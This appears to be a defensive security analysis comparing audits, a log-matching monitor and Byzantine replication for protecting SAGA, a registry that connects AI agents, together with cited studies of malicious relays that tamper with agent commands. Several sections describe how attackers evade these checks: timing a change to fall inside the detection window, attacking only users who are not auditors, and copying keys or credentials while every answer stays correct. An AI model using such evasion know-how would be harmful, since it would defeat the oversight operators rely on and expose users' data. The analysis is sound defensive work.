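For example, if the median delay is 62 milliseconds and σ is 0.10, the standard deviation is about 6 milliseconds. For a false-alarm rate of one in a million, z is 4.75, so W is 62 × e^0.475, or about 100 milliseconds.

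Laws and colleagues also used 100 milliseconds in their experiment. They chose it based on recorded round-trip times between Amazon's data centers, so that there would be almost no false alarms when the controller and verifier are in the eastern United States and the database is in the west.

The experiment did not test that choice, because all the components ran in containers on a single machine. Nobody has yet measured the monitor's false-alarm rate over a real long-distance connection. Round-trip times also leave out the time the database replicas take to store a change and the verifier takes to read it. A verifier that reads the log every 50 milliseconds can add up to 50 milliseconds to the delay, which is half of W.

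### False alarms per day

One false alarm per million requests sounds negligible, but a Provider that handles 100 requests a second handles 8.64 million a day. If each of them should change the database, the operator can expect about nine false alarms a day, and each could lead to the re-imaging of a healthy Provider. With λ such requests per second, the average time between false alarms is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda\,FP(W)}$$

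The table applies this to the example above.

| False-alarm rate per request | Window W | False alarms at 100 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 84 ms | 8,640 a day |
| 1 in a million | 100 ms | About 9 a day |
| 1 in 259 million | 110 ms | 1 a month |
| 1 in a billion | 113 ms | 1 every 116 days |

Research on failure detectors, programs that decide whether another computer has crashed, uses a similar measure. The monitored computer sends regular messages called heartbeats, and the detector reports a possible crash when one is late. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, measure accuracy by the average time between mistakes and how long each mistake lasts. They argue that the probability of a premature timeout is a poor general measure, because detectors use timeouts in different ways. In one of their examples, the detector must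 report a crash within 30 seconds and make at most one mistake a month.

By the figures in the table, SAGA-MON could meet the same target of one mistake a month by waiting about 11 milliseconds longer. The extra wait would be well worth it, but this estimate depends on the log-normal curve being accurate for delays that occur once in hundreds of millions of requests.

The averages also don't show that late records tend to cluster. One network fault can delay many requests, so nine false alarms a day might come in a single burst, after which the operator would re-image the Provider once.

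### When delays are longer than the model predicts

Small errors in the parameters can cause many false alarms. If σ is 0.20 instead of 0.10, a window of 100 milliseconds is too short for about one honest record in 120. At 100 requests a second, that causes nearly one false alarm a second. If traffic moves to a longer route and the median delay rises from 62 to 80 milliseconds, about 1.3% of honest records will also miss the window.

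The shape of the curve may also be wrong. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, sent heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan for a week and occasionally measured the round-trip time. It averaged 283 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 27. A log-normal curve with these values implies that only one round trip in a million takes longer than about 445 milliseconds, but the longest they recorded took 718. They also lost 0.4% of the heartbeats, often several in a row, and the longest gap lasted about two minutes.

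That connection crossed two continents in 2004, but more recent measurements within Europe show the same pattern. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, sent heartbeats every 10 milliseconds between computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. In one 24-hour recording, the median gap between arrivals was 10 milliseconds and 99% of gaps were under 18 milliseconds. A log-normal curve fitted to those two figures would put 99.9% of gaps under 22 milliseconds, but the actual 99.9th percentile was 67 milliseconds. The longest gap lasted 219.7 seconds.

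The researchers measured gaps between heartbeats, not delays, and used a protocol that doesn't resend lost messages. A database connection normally resends them, so a loss shows up as a delay. Detecting the loss and resending the data can take more than 100 milliseconds, so a single lost packet could cause a false alarm.

An operator can avoid assuming any particular curve. Chen and colleagues use an inequality that holds for every distribution with a finite mean E and variance V:

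$$\Pr(D>t)\le\frac{V}{V+(t-E)^2}\qquad\text{for } t>E$$

Here D is the delay. With a mean of 62 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 6.25 milliseconds, this guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most one in a million only if W is at least about 6.3 seconds. The log-normal assumption therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between 6.3 seconds and 100 milliseconds. Even with the longer window, the guarantee holds only while the mean and variance stay the same.

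The longer window gives an attacker more time. At 100 requests a second, an attacker who suppresses 30% of requests would suppress about 190 before the first alarm, compared with three if W is 100 milliseconds.

The operator can also test a window directly on an honest Provider. If n records arrive and none is later than W, the true rate of late records is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, provided that the delays are independent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million records, or a little over eight hours at 100 requests a second. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take nearly a year. The test should cover the Provider's heaviest traffic, because delays measured on a quiet night are a poor guide to those on a busy afternoon.

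### Windows that adapt to the network

Failure detectors often adjust their timeouts as conditions change. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company network that is busy during working hours and mostly idle at night. Their detector can regularly re-estimate the rate of lost messages and the mean and variance of the delay from the most recent heartbeats, and recalculate its settings. SAGA-MON could do the same with the delays of recently matched records, using a longer window in the afternoon than at night.

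The detector designed by Hayashibara and colleagues gives a level of suspicion, φ, instead of a simple verdict. If t is the time since the last heartbeat, and P(t) is the estimated probability that the next one takes longer than t to arrive, then

$$\varphi=-\log_{10}P(t)$$

A φ of 3 means an honest computer would be this late one time in 1,000, and a φ of 6 means one time in a million. For SAGA-MON, P(t) would be the false-alarm rate FP(t).

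A program can then respond in stages. In an example from Hayashibara and colleagues, one computer hands out jobs to others. At a low φ it stops sending new jobs to a silent computer, at a moderate φ it reassigns that computer's unfinished jobs, and at a high φ it removes the computer from its list. Stages would suit the Provider too, because re-imaging is a much more drastic step than rereading the logs. But by the log-normal estimate above, φ would rise from 3 to 9 in less than 30 milliseconds, which leaves no time to act between stages. Spacing the stages several seconds apart would be more practical.

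A monitor that adjusts its estimates can still produce false suspicions if it assumes the wrong distribution for the times between heartbeats. Hayashibara and colleagues assumed a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a threshold of 8 should mean one mistake in 100 million, but in their test, single lost heartbeats still caused false suspicions at thresholds between 8 and 12.

Their method is now in common use, and some products allow for this problem. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* gives an example configuration with a threshold of 10 and a minimum standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. This minimum, which is as long as the entire window Laws and colleagues used, prevents a quiet spell from making the detector too strict.

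Using a better algorithm has limited benefit when the deadline is short. Wang and colleagues replayed their recordings through ten detectors and tried many settings for each. At 100 heartbeats a second, with a moderate load on the computers and a limit of 100 milliseconds to detect a crash, the lowest mistake rate was about one every 14 seconds. With a limit of two seconds, it was about one every 34 minutes. No detector was best under all conditions. The computers belonged to a shared research network, and a connection between two cloud data centers is probably steadier. Still, the results are a good reason to measure delays on the actual connection before relying on a limit of 100 milliseconds.

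The verifier may also cause the delay. *Lifeguard* (2017) points out that a failure detector that is running slowly can report healthy computers as failed. Similarly, an overloaded verifier could read a record late and blame the Provider. To guard against this, the operator can have a trusted network monitor note when each record arrives, and the verifier can compare that time with W rather than the time it reads the record. The database's timestamps would not be safe to use instead, because a malicious database could backdate a late record.

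### How an attacker could exploit the window

Laws and colleagues do not analyse attacks on the timing of messages, so what follows is inferred from their rules.

An attacker might try to delay storing every change until just before W runs out. Suppose the Provider tells Bob that it has revoked Notes but waits 90 milliseconds to store the change, and in that time gives Mallory's agent a key for contacting Notes. The verifier can still catch this, because the Provider gave out the key after telling Bob that the revocation had succeeded.

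The controller can do better by also delaying its answer to Bob. It receives the revocation, gives Mallory's agent a key, and only then stores the revocation and reports success. The two requests now overlap, so a verifier that accepts any valid order for overlapping requests will find nothing wrong. W doesn't prevent this, because it starts only when the Provider answers. The operator therefore needs a separate deadline for answers. With a five-second deadline, the controller could still keep Notes reachable for almost five seconds after each attempt to revoke it.

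Replicated systems have a similar weakness. A malicious leader can delay each message until just before the timeout at which the other replicas would replace the leader. *Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2011) shows that faulty machines can severely slow some systems that still meet the formal requirements for correct operation.

Another kind of attacker might want to cause false alarms. The median delay is 62 milliseconds and the window is 100, so slowing a typical record by another 38 milliseconds is enough to trigger one. An attacker might do this without compromising the Provider, by flooding it with requests or overloading a machine it shares with other customers. The operator would then re-image a healthy Provider, perhaps repeatedly, or start ignoring the alarms.

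The best defence against false alarms is to treat a missing record as suspicious and check again before re-imaging. After W has passed, the verifier can warn the operator and keep looking for the record on the replicas' disks for several more seconds. If the record turns up unaltered, it was probably delayed. If it is still missing while later changes continue to arrive, an ordinary network delay is a much less plausible explanation. The verifier doesn't need to wait when a record has been altered, because a delay can't change a record's contents, such as a budget from 3 to 30.

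An attacker can also exploit an adaptive window by slowing the Provider a little more each day, so that long delays look normal and the verifier keeps extending W. Faulty replicas can similarly lengthen timeouts in the replication protocol PBFT. The operator can limit this risk to W by setting a maximum for it and measuring network delays with test messages that don't pass through the Provider.

To choose that maximum, the operator should also measure delays under attack. Milošević, Cason and colleagues did this for BoundBFT, a replication protocol that relies on a limit on message delays. They designed attacks to combine with late messages and looked for a limit that gave high confidence the protocol would still work correctly. An operator could similarly flood a test copy of the Provider with requests, slow its connections, and record how late honest changes become.

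## Measured detection over time, and what each method misses

Laws and colleagues ran audits and a monitor against a malicious controller for 60 seconds. They report that the monitor caught every injected attack after a short delay, and that the audits caught about the three or four that the formula predicts. Most of that gap comes from differences in how detections are counted for the two methods.

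### The 60-second experiment

The controller attacked each request with probability 0.3 and otherwise handled it honestly. In an attack, it altered or suppressed the message in a way that depended on the kind of request and the message's direction. It treated all users and agents alike.

The auditor ran four checks every 15 seconds. Only three of them could meet an attack, because the controller never tampered with identity checks. That amounts to one useful check every five seconds, so the expected number of detections by time T is

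$$\left\lfloor \frac{T}{5} \right\rfloor \times 0.3$$

In 60 seconds the auditor completes 12 useful checks and can expect 3.6 detections. The chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.7¹², or 98.6%. This chance passes 50% after ten seconds and reaches 88% after 30.

For the monitor, the researchers recorded traffic in a trusted layer between the web server and the Provider's program, and queried the database. They set the window W to 100 milliseconds.

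Laws and colleagues turned re-imaging off to count detections for the whole minute. One attack can set off several alarms. For example, if the controller suppresses a change, later requests that depend on it may also fail to match. The researchers therefore counted each attack only once.

They graph detections over time. In their discussion, they say that the audits' detections agreed with the expected number, but in the graph's caption they say that the audit curve is the expected number, so that curve is a calculation. They do not report how many times they ran the experiment or how many attacks the audits actually detected.

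### How strong the evidence is

Agreement with the formula is weak evidence when the numbers are this small. With 12 checks that each succeed 30% of the time, a single run produces between two and five detections about 80% of the time. An audit only two-thirds as effective would average 2.4 detections, so one run could easily fail to show the difference.

The formula may not be quite right for this experiment, because each check consists of several requests. If the controller attacked each of those requests independently, the expected number of detections would be 4.7 instead of 3.6. A minute of data is too little to tell which figure is correct.

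A bigger limitation is that the experiment assumes the attacker treats an auditor like everyone else, which is what an auditor most needs to know. The controller picked its targets at random and ignored who was asking, so the auditor's requests were bound to be a fair sample. The agreement suggests that the checks can detect these attacks when they are present in the auditor's sample, but it doesn't show that a real attacker would choose targets this way.

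The monitor's perfect score was measured on attacks from probably only four of the six categories open to a malicious controller. Laws and colleagues describe the tested attacks as representative of every category, but they left out attacks on the identity check. Data theft was presumably missing too, since the controller only altered or suppressed messages, and copying data does neither. The database was honest throughout, so the experiment also did not test the seven attacks that start there.

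The large number of attacks by the controller doesn't help much either, because the verifier applies fixed rules and will catch a given trick nearly every time or nearly never. A hundred suppressed revocations therefore test little beyond the rule for suppressed revocations.

An attack rate of 30% is high, though other research makes similar assumptions. *IMMACULATE* assumes that a dishonest model company cheats on at least 10% of requests, because it would gain little by cheating less often. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Provider, where an attacker may want only one thing, such as Mallory's access to Bob's agent.

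Laws and colleagues also don't report the number of false alarms, so we can't tell how often an operator would re-image a healthy Provider. Even a count of zero would have meant little for the monitor, because everything ran on one machine.

In tests of other intermediaries, Wu and colleagues used an automatic screen to look for harmful additions to code and setup instructions. It flagged 91 of the 3,332 relay responses, but all 91 proved harmless on review. Many had been flagged for ordinary software packages that suited the task, and others because of errors in the screening program.

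*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also reports results for services that secretly answered 30% of requests with a different model. Its audit caught them 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. These figures exclude pairs of models that the method could barely tell apart. In a live test, the audit also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies offering the same model, because the companies compressed and ran it differently. Those differences were real but don't indicate an attacker.

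False alarms also make rare attacks much harder to find. If honest services sometimes fail a check, the auditor has to detect a small rise in the failure rate. Catching an intermediary that attacks a tenth as often can then take up to 100 times as many checks, instead of ten times. SAGA's fixed answers should keep the increase close to tenfold for the Provider's auditors, except when they test permitted contact over an unreliable network.

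### Why the two counts differ

Suppose users send the Provider ten requests a second, or 600 a minute, and the controller corrupts about 180 of those 600. The monitor examines all 600 and should report about 180 attacks. In the same minute, the auditor has 12 useful chances to detect an attack and reports three or four.

The auditor never received the requests involved in the other attacks, so it didn't overlook them in the ordinary sense. An audit samples the attacker's behaviour, while the monitor examines all of it. If twice as many people used the Provider, the monitor's count of attacks would double and the auditor's would stay the same.

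The monitor also has the advantage of a trusted record. *Rewriting the Response Path* reports a test of detectors that had no such record and had to judge from the content alone whether a relay had altered a model's response. The best detector looked for text that a language model rated as improbable. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 30% of the altered responses in one set of programming tasks and 9% in another. The relay had inserted valid, plausible code, so the text contained few signs of tampering. SAGA-MON doesn't have to judge whether a budget of 30 looks suspicious, because its record shows that Bob asked for 3.

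### Speed and exposure

The operator would re-image after the first alarm, so the table compares how long each method takes to raise that alarm and how many requests the attacker corrupts before it. The figures are calculated averages for ten ordinary requests a second, with time starting when the attacker takes over the controller. They assume that the auditor runs one useful check every five seconds and notices a failure at once, and that the monitor reads its logs continuously and waits the full 100 milliseconds.

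| Attack rate α | Audit: time to first alarm | Monitor: time to first alarm | Audit: requests corrupted | Monitor: requests corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 50 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 50 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 83 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds | 50 | 1 |

The audit allows 50 corrupted requests here, compared with 37.5 in the earlier calculation, because only three of its four checks can detect these attacks.

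The monitor's detection times grow only because a cautious attacker takes longer to corrupt its first request. At α = 0.001, that request comes after 100 seconds on average, and the alarm follows a tenth of a second later. Caution therefore doesn't help the attacker against the monitor. It does give the attacker more time before an audit detects it, but no extra corrupted requests.

The gap widens on a busier Provider. At 100 requests a second and α = 0.3, the same audit would allow 500 corrupted requests, while the monitor would allow the first one and about three more as it waited for the missing record.

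The difference is greatest for an attacker who corrupts one request and stops. With 50 ordinary requests for every useful check, that attacker has about a 1 in 51 chance of hitting a check. The monitor should catch the same attack every time if its rules cover it.

Even a fast alarm is raised only after the Provider has given the wrong answer. Suppose the corrupted request gives Mallory's agent a key for Bob's agent. In the example by Laws and colleagues, Bob's agent hands over his bank account number in its first reply to Mallory. They also timed an honest version of the expense report, in which the models spent about 19 seconds thinking. An alarm raised a tenth of a second after the Provider issued the key would probably arrive before that first reply, but it would help only if it paused Bob's agent automatically. If the operator has to read the alarm and then warn Bob, the money may be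 at risk whichever method raised the alarm.

### Which attacks each method covers

The next table compares the methods across the six categories of attack. The last column shows which methods could have encountered each kind of attack in the 60-second experiment. The other columns are inferred from each method's rules.

| Category | Audit | Monitor | Faced in the experiment by |
|---|---|---|---|
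| Keeping a user out of the system | Usually misses it, because the auditor registers only once, before the cycles begin | Catches it, because the stored account must match the request | Monitor |
| Undermining attributability | Catches a Provider that admits anyone, but not one that admits only an accomplice | Misses it, because the account matches the request and the identity check happens elsewhere | Neither |
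| Extracting private data | Misses it, because every answer is still correct | Misses it, because every record is still correct | Neither |
| Preventing an owner from managing an agent | Catches dropped revocations, but the basic cycle never edits a policy | Catches it, because the change is missing or wrong | Both |
| Allowing forbidden contact | Catches it if the attacker treats the auditor's agents like everyone else's | Catches wrong decisions, but not the use of stolen keys | Both |
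| Blocking permitted contact | Catches it on the same condition | Catches it if the request reaches the point where the monitor records traffic | Both |

Laws and colleagues do not say which of their 16 attacks each method would detect. Judging by the rules, the monitor should catch 12, missing the skipped identity check and three attacks that only copy data. The basic audit cycle should catch eight if the attacker targets everyone. An auditor who also counted keys and contacts, edited policies and kept opening new accounts could catch 13, missing only the same three data-copying attacks.

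The monitor reaches 12 only with careful comparisons. In one attack, the controller changes Bob's password before storing it. The Provider stores only a hash of the password, so the verifier has to hash the password in Bob's request before comparing the two. In another attack, the controller gives Mallory's agent all the keys of Bob's agent. If the controller removes only one key from the database, the stored change looks correct, so the verifier has to check the answer itself for the extra keys.

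### Gaps in the audit

The basic cycle sets an agent's policy at registration and never changes it, so it misses one of the 16 attacks, in which the database applies Bob's new policy to a different agent and reports success. The auditor can detect this attack by registering two agents that may talk, changing the policy to forbid contact, and then asking for contact again.

The gap is much harder to close for attacks aimed at other people. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one model router in the study by Liu and colleagues changed instructions only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking the user. An auditor who approved each command by hand would have found nothing wrong.

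Most real users might still have been exposed. Liu and colleagues also set up poorly protected relays as decoys and observed strangers running 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex through them. They report that 401 of these sessions were already running without approval. If those sessions are typical, the attack rate could be close to zero for a cautious auditor and high for nearly everyone else. *KBF* acknowledges the same limit, since its estimates of how often a service swaps models may be wrong if the service chooses a model based on the request's content or recognises the audit.

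The monitor should avoid this problem at the Provider, because it examines everyone's requests. The experiment didn't test this advantage, since the controller attacked everyone alike.

### Gaps in the monitor

Syros and colleagues specify an exchange between the Provider and an outside identity service, but the monitor doesn't record it. If the controller opens an account for Mallory without contacting that service, the database contains exactly the account Mallory asked for, so the monitor finds nothing wrong.

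The operator could extend the monitor to record the Provider's traffic with the identity service, and require a successful identity check for every new account. This would catch even an attacker who lets in only one accomplice, a case an audit would almost certainly miss. The check would still depend on the identity service being honest.

The monitor also misses requests that disappear before it can record them. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a system for tracing harm caused by groups of agents, points out that ordinary agent logs contain no proof that they are complete.

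Suppose an attacker controls a load balancer, a machine that spreads traffic among the Provider's web servers, and uses it to drop Bob's revocation. The verifier has no record of the revocation, so it can't detect that the change is missing. If the load balancer can't decrypt the traffic, Bob notices that he got no answer. If the load balancer handles the encryption, it can send Bob a false confirmation that the revocation succeeded.

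An audit can catch this attack because the auditor, like Bob, is on the far side of the load balancer. The auditor would find that the revoked test agent was still reachable, and the intermediary would fail the audit. The operator could also have each client number its requests, so that a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing request. Otherwise, the operator should record traffic as close to the users as possible.

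The monitor also needs at least one record that the attacker can't write. Wu and colleagues compared what six relays charged with the usage the relays reported, and the two agreed to the cent. But one of these relays had reported 4,418 input tokens (the small pieces of text by which such services bill) for a question that the official service counted as 36. The bill matched the usage report because the relay controlled both, so the discrepancy appeared only when the researchers compared the report with the official service's count.

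### Theft that leaves every answer correct

Both methods miss an attacker who only copies data. Wu and colleagues make the same point about relays, which can store whole conversations while returning correct answers. Liu and colleagues' decoy relays received 99 credentials in the 440 Codex sessions. An attacker running such a relay could have copied these credentials without changing any responses.

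Stealing keys from the Provider can also get around the contact policy. When Bob registers an agent, a malicious database can copy the agent's one-time keys and contact details and send them to Mallory, who can then try to contact the agent directly. Laws and colleagues count this as forbidden contact, but neither method would detect it as such. Mallory never asks the Provider for anything, so there is no wrong decision to find, and the keys are still in the database.

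Bob's agent could help expose the theft, because it can recognise its own one-time keys and the database lists which ones the Provider has handed out. If a caller presents a key that the database still lists as unused, someone has leaked it. To check for this, agents would have to report the keys that callers present, which SAGA-MON doesn't require.

An auditor could similarly set a trap by registering an agent whose policy admits nobody. Any caller that presents one of that agent's keys must have stolen the key or received it against the policy. The trap catches only a thief who uses that agent's keys, so it would miss one interested only in Bob.

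## What each method costs, and when prevention is worth its price

Audits and monitoring both use some of the Provider's capacity. Laws and colleagues compared how many requests the Provider could handle with each method and with plain SAGA, which had replicas but no audits or monitor. For the most common kind of request, the Provider reached about 95% of plain SAGA's throughput with the monitor and about 85% with audits. With Byzantine fault-tolerant replication, which stops false answers from taking effect, it reached about 1%.

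At these rates, a Provider that normally handles 1,000 requests a second would handle 950 with the monitor, 850 with audits and 10 with Byzantine replication.

### The load from audits

The 85% figure comes from a test in which audits made up 25% of the load. The detection experiment instead ran four checks every 15 seconds, so the figure does not measure the audit's overhead in that experiment.

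A full audit cycle takes about ten requests: one for the check with invalid credentials and three for each of the other three checks. If the system handles ten ordinary requests a second, running a cycle every 15 seconds makes audits about 6% of the total load. Running one every three seconds would raise that to 25%. The table shows how much protection the extra load provides, assuming the checks are evenly spaced and can all reveal the attack.

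| Time between cycles | Audits' share of the load | Ordinary requests corrupted before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 6% | 37.5 |
| 3 seconds | 25% | 7.5 |
| 0.4 seconds | 71% | 1 |

The monitor also lets through only about one corrupted request when the attack rate is low, and it reduces throughput by 5%. An operator who can run either method therefore gets far more protection per unit of capacity from the monitor. Auditors can cut a cycle from ten requests to about six by using the same agents for many contact checks.

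The 85% is also higher than one might expect. If audits take a quarter of the capacity and each audit request takes as much work as an ordinary one, ordinary users should be left with 75%. Either audit requests take less work or the researchers counted some of them as throughput, but they don't say which.

### Delay for the agents

Laws and colleagues also estimated how long three tasks would take with one agent in Europe, the other in Asia, the controller in the eastern United States and the database in the west. Plain SAGA took 0.323 seconds to put the two agents in touch. Neither monitoring nor auditing raised this above 0.338 seconds, but Byzantine replication raised it to 2.452 seconds. The totals below are the sum of the models' processing time, the messages between the agents and one contact request.

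| Task | Models' thinking time | Total with plain SAGA | Total with Byzantine replication | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 8.3 s | 9.2 s | 11.4 s | 23% |
| Filing an expense report | 18.6 s | 19.6 s | 21.7 s | 11% |
| Writing a joint blog post | 34.3 s | 35.5 s | 37.6 s | 6% |

Most agents could tolerate two extra seconds, especially as they contact the Provider only when they need a new access token. The loss of capacity is a much bigger problem.

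The 2.452-second figure also applies only when all the database replicas are on the same local network. Byzantine replication needs several rounds of messages, so it would be slower with replicas in different cities. But keeping them in one place makes it easier for a single insider to reach more of them than the system can tolerate.

### Privacy and trust

An auditor needs no special access and sees only their own test data, so audits don't compromise anyone else's privacy. The main drawback is the time people spend keeping the test agents looking natural.

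The monitor requires the operator's cooperation, and it reads everyone's requests in plain text. At the Provider, these requests contain passwords, email addresses, contact policies and a record of whose agents contact whose. On a router, they would contain prompts, source code and access keys. An attacker who broke into the verifier could steal all of this without breaking into the Provider, and could also switch off the alarms.

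The operator can reduce this risk by keeping less data. The component that records traffic could replace each password with its hash before writing the log, and the verifier could delete each request after matching it and updating its copy of the database. But investigators would then have less history to work with after an attack.

The two methods also differ in who learns of an attack. The monitor alerts the operator, who may prefer to keep quiet about a break-in. An auditor can warn other users directly but may have trouble convincing them, because anyone could falsely claim that the Provider failed a test. Signed answers would help, because the auditor could show anyone the Provider's signed confirmation that it had revoked an agent, along with a later signed answer handing out that agent's key.

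### From alarm to repair

Suppose the verifier finds that the Provider gave Mallory's agent a key for Bob's agent, although Bob's policy excludes Mallory. The operator first confirms the alarm, which takes little time here because the recorded answer contradicts the policy. A missing record or a failed contact would need further checking, since a delay could explain it.

The operator then re-images the part at fault, or both parts if the evidence doesn't show which one failed. The operator should first copy the disks and logs, because re-imaging destroys evidence of how the attacker got in.

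Meanwhile, users pause their agents. They should do this on the devices where the agents run, because a compromised Provider could discard a pause request just as it discards a revocation. A paused agent must also refuse the access tokens it has already issued, since these work without the Provider.

Re-imaging helps only if the new image is clean. An operator who re-imaged from LiteLLM's "latest" container image during the October compromise could have reinstalled the attacker's code. Operators must also replace every key and password that the old copy could read.

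The attack continues during the repair, so if the repair takes R seconds after the alarm, the attacker corrupts another λαR requests. The table adds this number to the earlier estimates of 50 requests for the audit and about one for the monitor. It assumes ten ordinary requests a second and a five-minute repair.

| Attack rate α | Corrupted during the repair | Total with audits | Total with the monitor |
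|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 900 | 950 | 901 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 80 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 53 | 4 |

The monitor's faster alarm makes almost no difference against an aggressive attacker unless the response is also fast. An operator who uses a monitor should therefore automate the first step of the response, for example by having sensitive agents refuse all new contacts as soon as an alarm sounds. This step is easy to reverse, so a false alarm that triggers it would do less harm than one that triggers re-imaging.

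### What re-imaging leaves behind

Re-imaging replaces software but doesn't correct the records that the attacker changed. If the monitor raised the alarm, the operator has a list of the affected requests and can repair each record. A failed audit doesn't identify any real requests that also went wrong, and there may be dozens, so every owner has to check their own policies and agents.

Users can limit some of the remaining harm. If the attacker copied the one-time keys belonging to Bob's agent, Bob can upload new keys and have the agent delete the private halves of the old ones, so that any unused stolen keys no longer work. He can also cancel any access token that Mallory's agent holds.

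The main argument for prevention is that nobody can undo a contact that has already happened or take back stolen data. A stolen password may also open Bob's accounts on other services if he reused it.

### How Byzantine replication prevents attacks

SAGA-BFT, the preventive design by Laws and colleagues, runs both the controller and the database on 3f+1 replicas, of which up to f may be malicious.

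The number 3f+1 follows from two requirements. The system has to keep working if f replicas stay silent, so it must be able to decide with answers from the other n − f. But the silent replicas may be honest and merely slow, in which case as many as f of those that answered could be lying. The honest answers must still outnumber the false ones:

$$(n-f)-f>f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n>3f$$

Suppose one of four replicas is malicious, and Bob revokes his agent Notes. In a typical protocol, the leader proposes the revocation, the replicas exchange copies of what they received, and they vote to commit it only after three of the four agree. Bob's software accepts the result once two replicas return the same answer, because at least one of them must be honest. If the malicious replica is the leader and ignores Bob's request, the others detect that nothing has happened and replace it as leader. If it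 sends them different versions, they find the conflict when they compare messages.

This comparison takes many messages. In Raft, the leader sends each entry to the other replicas and they reply, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of replicas. When every replica writes to every other, it grows with the square of the number of replicas, and a single round takes 12 messages with four replicas and 90 with ten.

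That growth probably doesn't explain most of the measured slowdown. When Laws and colleagues raised the number of tolerated faults from one to three, which takes ten replicas instead of four, throughput fell only slightly. Much of the slowdown may come from the software. Plain SAGA ran on the database RethinkDB, and SAGA-BFT ran on another, BigchainDB, which treats every change as a blockchain transaction. Laws and colleagues also point out that general-purpose Byzantine replication is slower than protocols designed for a particular system. The 1% comes from one prototype, and a purpose-built version might do considerably better.

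In another respect, the 1% is too favourable, because the test replicated only the database. A complete SAGA-BFT would also have to replicate the controller, which is custom software, so no ready-made product does this. Mistakes are likely, and past bugs in Byzantine protocols have created the weaknesses the protocols were meant to prevent.

Even a perfect SAGA-BFT would not stop data theft, and its guarantee would fail if the operator installed the same malicious release on more than f replicas.

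### Protecting only the most sensitive agents

SAGA-HYB reduces overhead by giving the strongest protection only to the agents that need it. It divides users and agents among shards, each with its own controller and database, and a router sends each request to the shard that handles the relevant user or agent. An agent that makes payments could go on a shard with Byzantine replication, a calendar agent on one with a monitor, and agents that pose little risk on plain replicated shards.

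Suppose there are n shards, b of them with Byzantine replication and the rest with monitors. If requests are spread evenly, the average time for a contact request is

$$\text{RTT}_{\text{router}}+\frac{(n-b)\,T_{\text{MON}}+b\,T_{\text{BFT}}}{n}$$

where RTT is the round trip to the router, and the two values of T are the times for a monitored and a Byzantine shard. The printed formula also divides the router's round trip by n, but Laws and colleagues describe adding it whole, and their result fits that version.

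With ten shards, one of them Byzantine, the reported total is 0.632 seconds, roughly twice the time for plain SAGA. A monitored shard takes about 0.33 seconds and the Byzantine one takes 2.452, so the average is (9 × 0.33 + 2.452)/10, or 0.54 seconds. A round trip to the router adds about 0.09 seconds.

This average combines very different waits for users, about 0.42 seconds for a request to a monitored shard and about 2.54 seconds for one to the Byzantine shard. It also doesn't account for capacity. If the Byzantine shard handles 1% as many requests as a plain one, and the nine monitored shards are running at full capacity, the Byzantine shard can take only about one request in 850. SAGA-HYB therefore works best when the sensitive agents are few or rarely need new contacts.

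Dividing the system also limits the damage from a break-in, because an attacker who takes over one of ten shards reaches only about a tenth of the records. But the router handles every request, so it is another intermediary that an attacker might compromise. As with a load balancer, the operator should record traffic before it reaches the router, and auditors should send their checks through it like any other request.

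A weak shard may also endanger agents on a strong one. If a plain shard registers Mallory without an identity check, a Byzantine shard may still let Mallory contact Bob's agent, provided Bob's policy allows the name Mallory registered under. Operators should probably apply the strongest protection to all user registrations, which are much rarer than contact requests.

### Preventing tampering by relays

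SAGA-BFT protects decisions and stored records, but a router's main job is to carry messages. Researchers have proposed several other ways to protect these.

One way to prevent tampering is to send each message by several routes. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) uses an odd number of routes, such as five. Three carry the full message with its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message only if more than half of the routes deliver the same hash, so an attacker who controls two of the five can't get a false message accepted. In tests on teams of agents, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled fewer than half of the routes, and always succeeded above that. Having another model judge each message used 35 times as many tokens and, in some tests, blocked more than 40% of the harmless messages.

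The method assumes that no single attacker controls most of the routes. This assumption was not tested, because all the routes in the tests ran on one shared system. Lun and colleagues advise spreading five routes over three companies, with at most two routes each, but two companies might secretly resell the same service or run the same compromised software. The method also doesn't protect privacy, since three relays read the full message instead of one. It also needs the sender's cooperation. An agent can't protect a model's response by asking the question five times, because the model may give five different answers.

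*Rewriting the Response Path* proposes signed responses, which need only one answer but depend on the model company's cooperation. A small program beside the agent checks each signature before the agent acts. The signature covers the name and arguments of each tool call, along with a hash of the request, so a relay can't reuse an old response. Harmless changes, such as the reordering of fields that relays often do, don't invalidate the signature. The program is set in advance to require signatures, so the relay can't just remove them.

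In tests, this program rejected every altered response and none of 694 unaltered ones. It added about three milliseconds to responses that typically took 18 seconds. With 694 trials, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as 0.4%. The tests did not cover relays that convert responses between companies' formats. The agent must get the company's public key through a channel that the relay doesn't control. Ordinary text remains unsigned, so a relay could still change an explanation or a warning that the user reads.

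An enclave can protect the relay without any help from the model company. An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. AEGIS, the design in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, ends the client's encrypted connection inside an enclave, which forwards each message unchanged to one of a fixed list of model companies. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the code in the enclave, and the client sends nothing until this matches the fingerprint of code it has already inspected. The relay's operator still handles accounts and billing but sees only encrypted messages.

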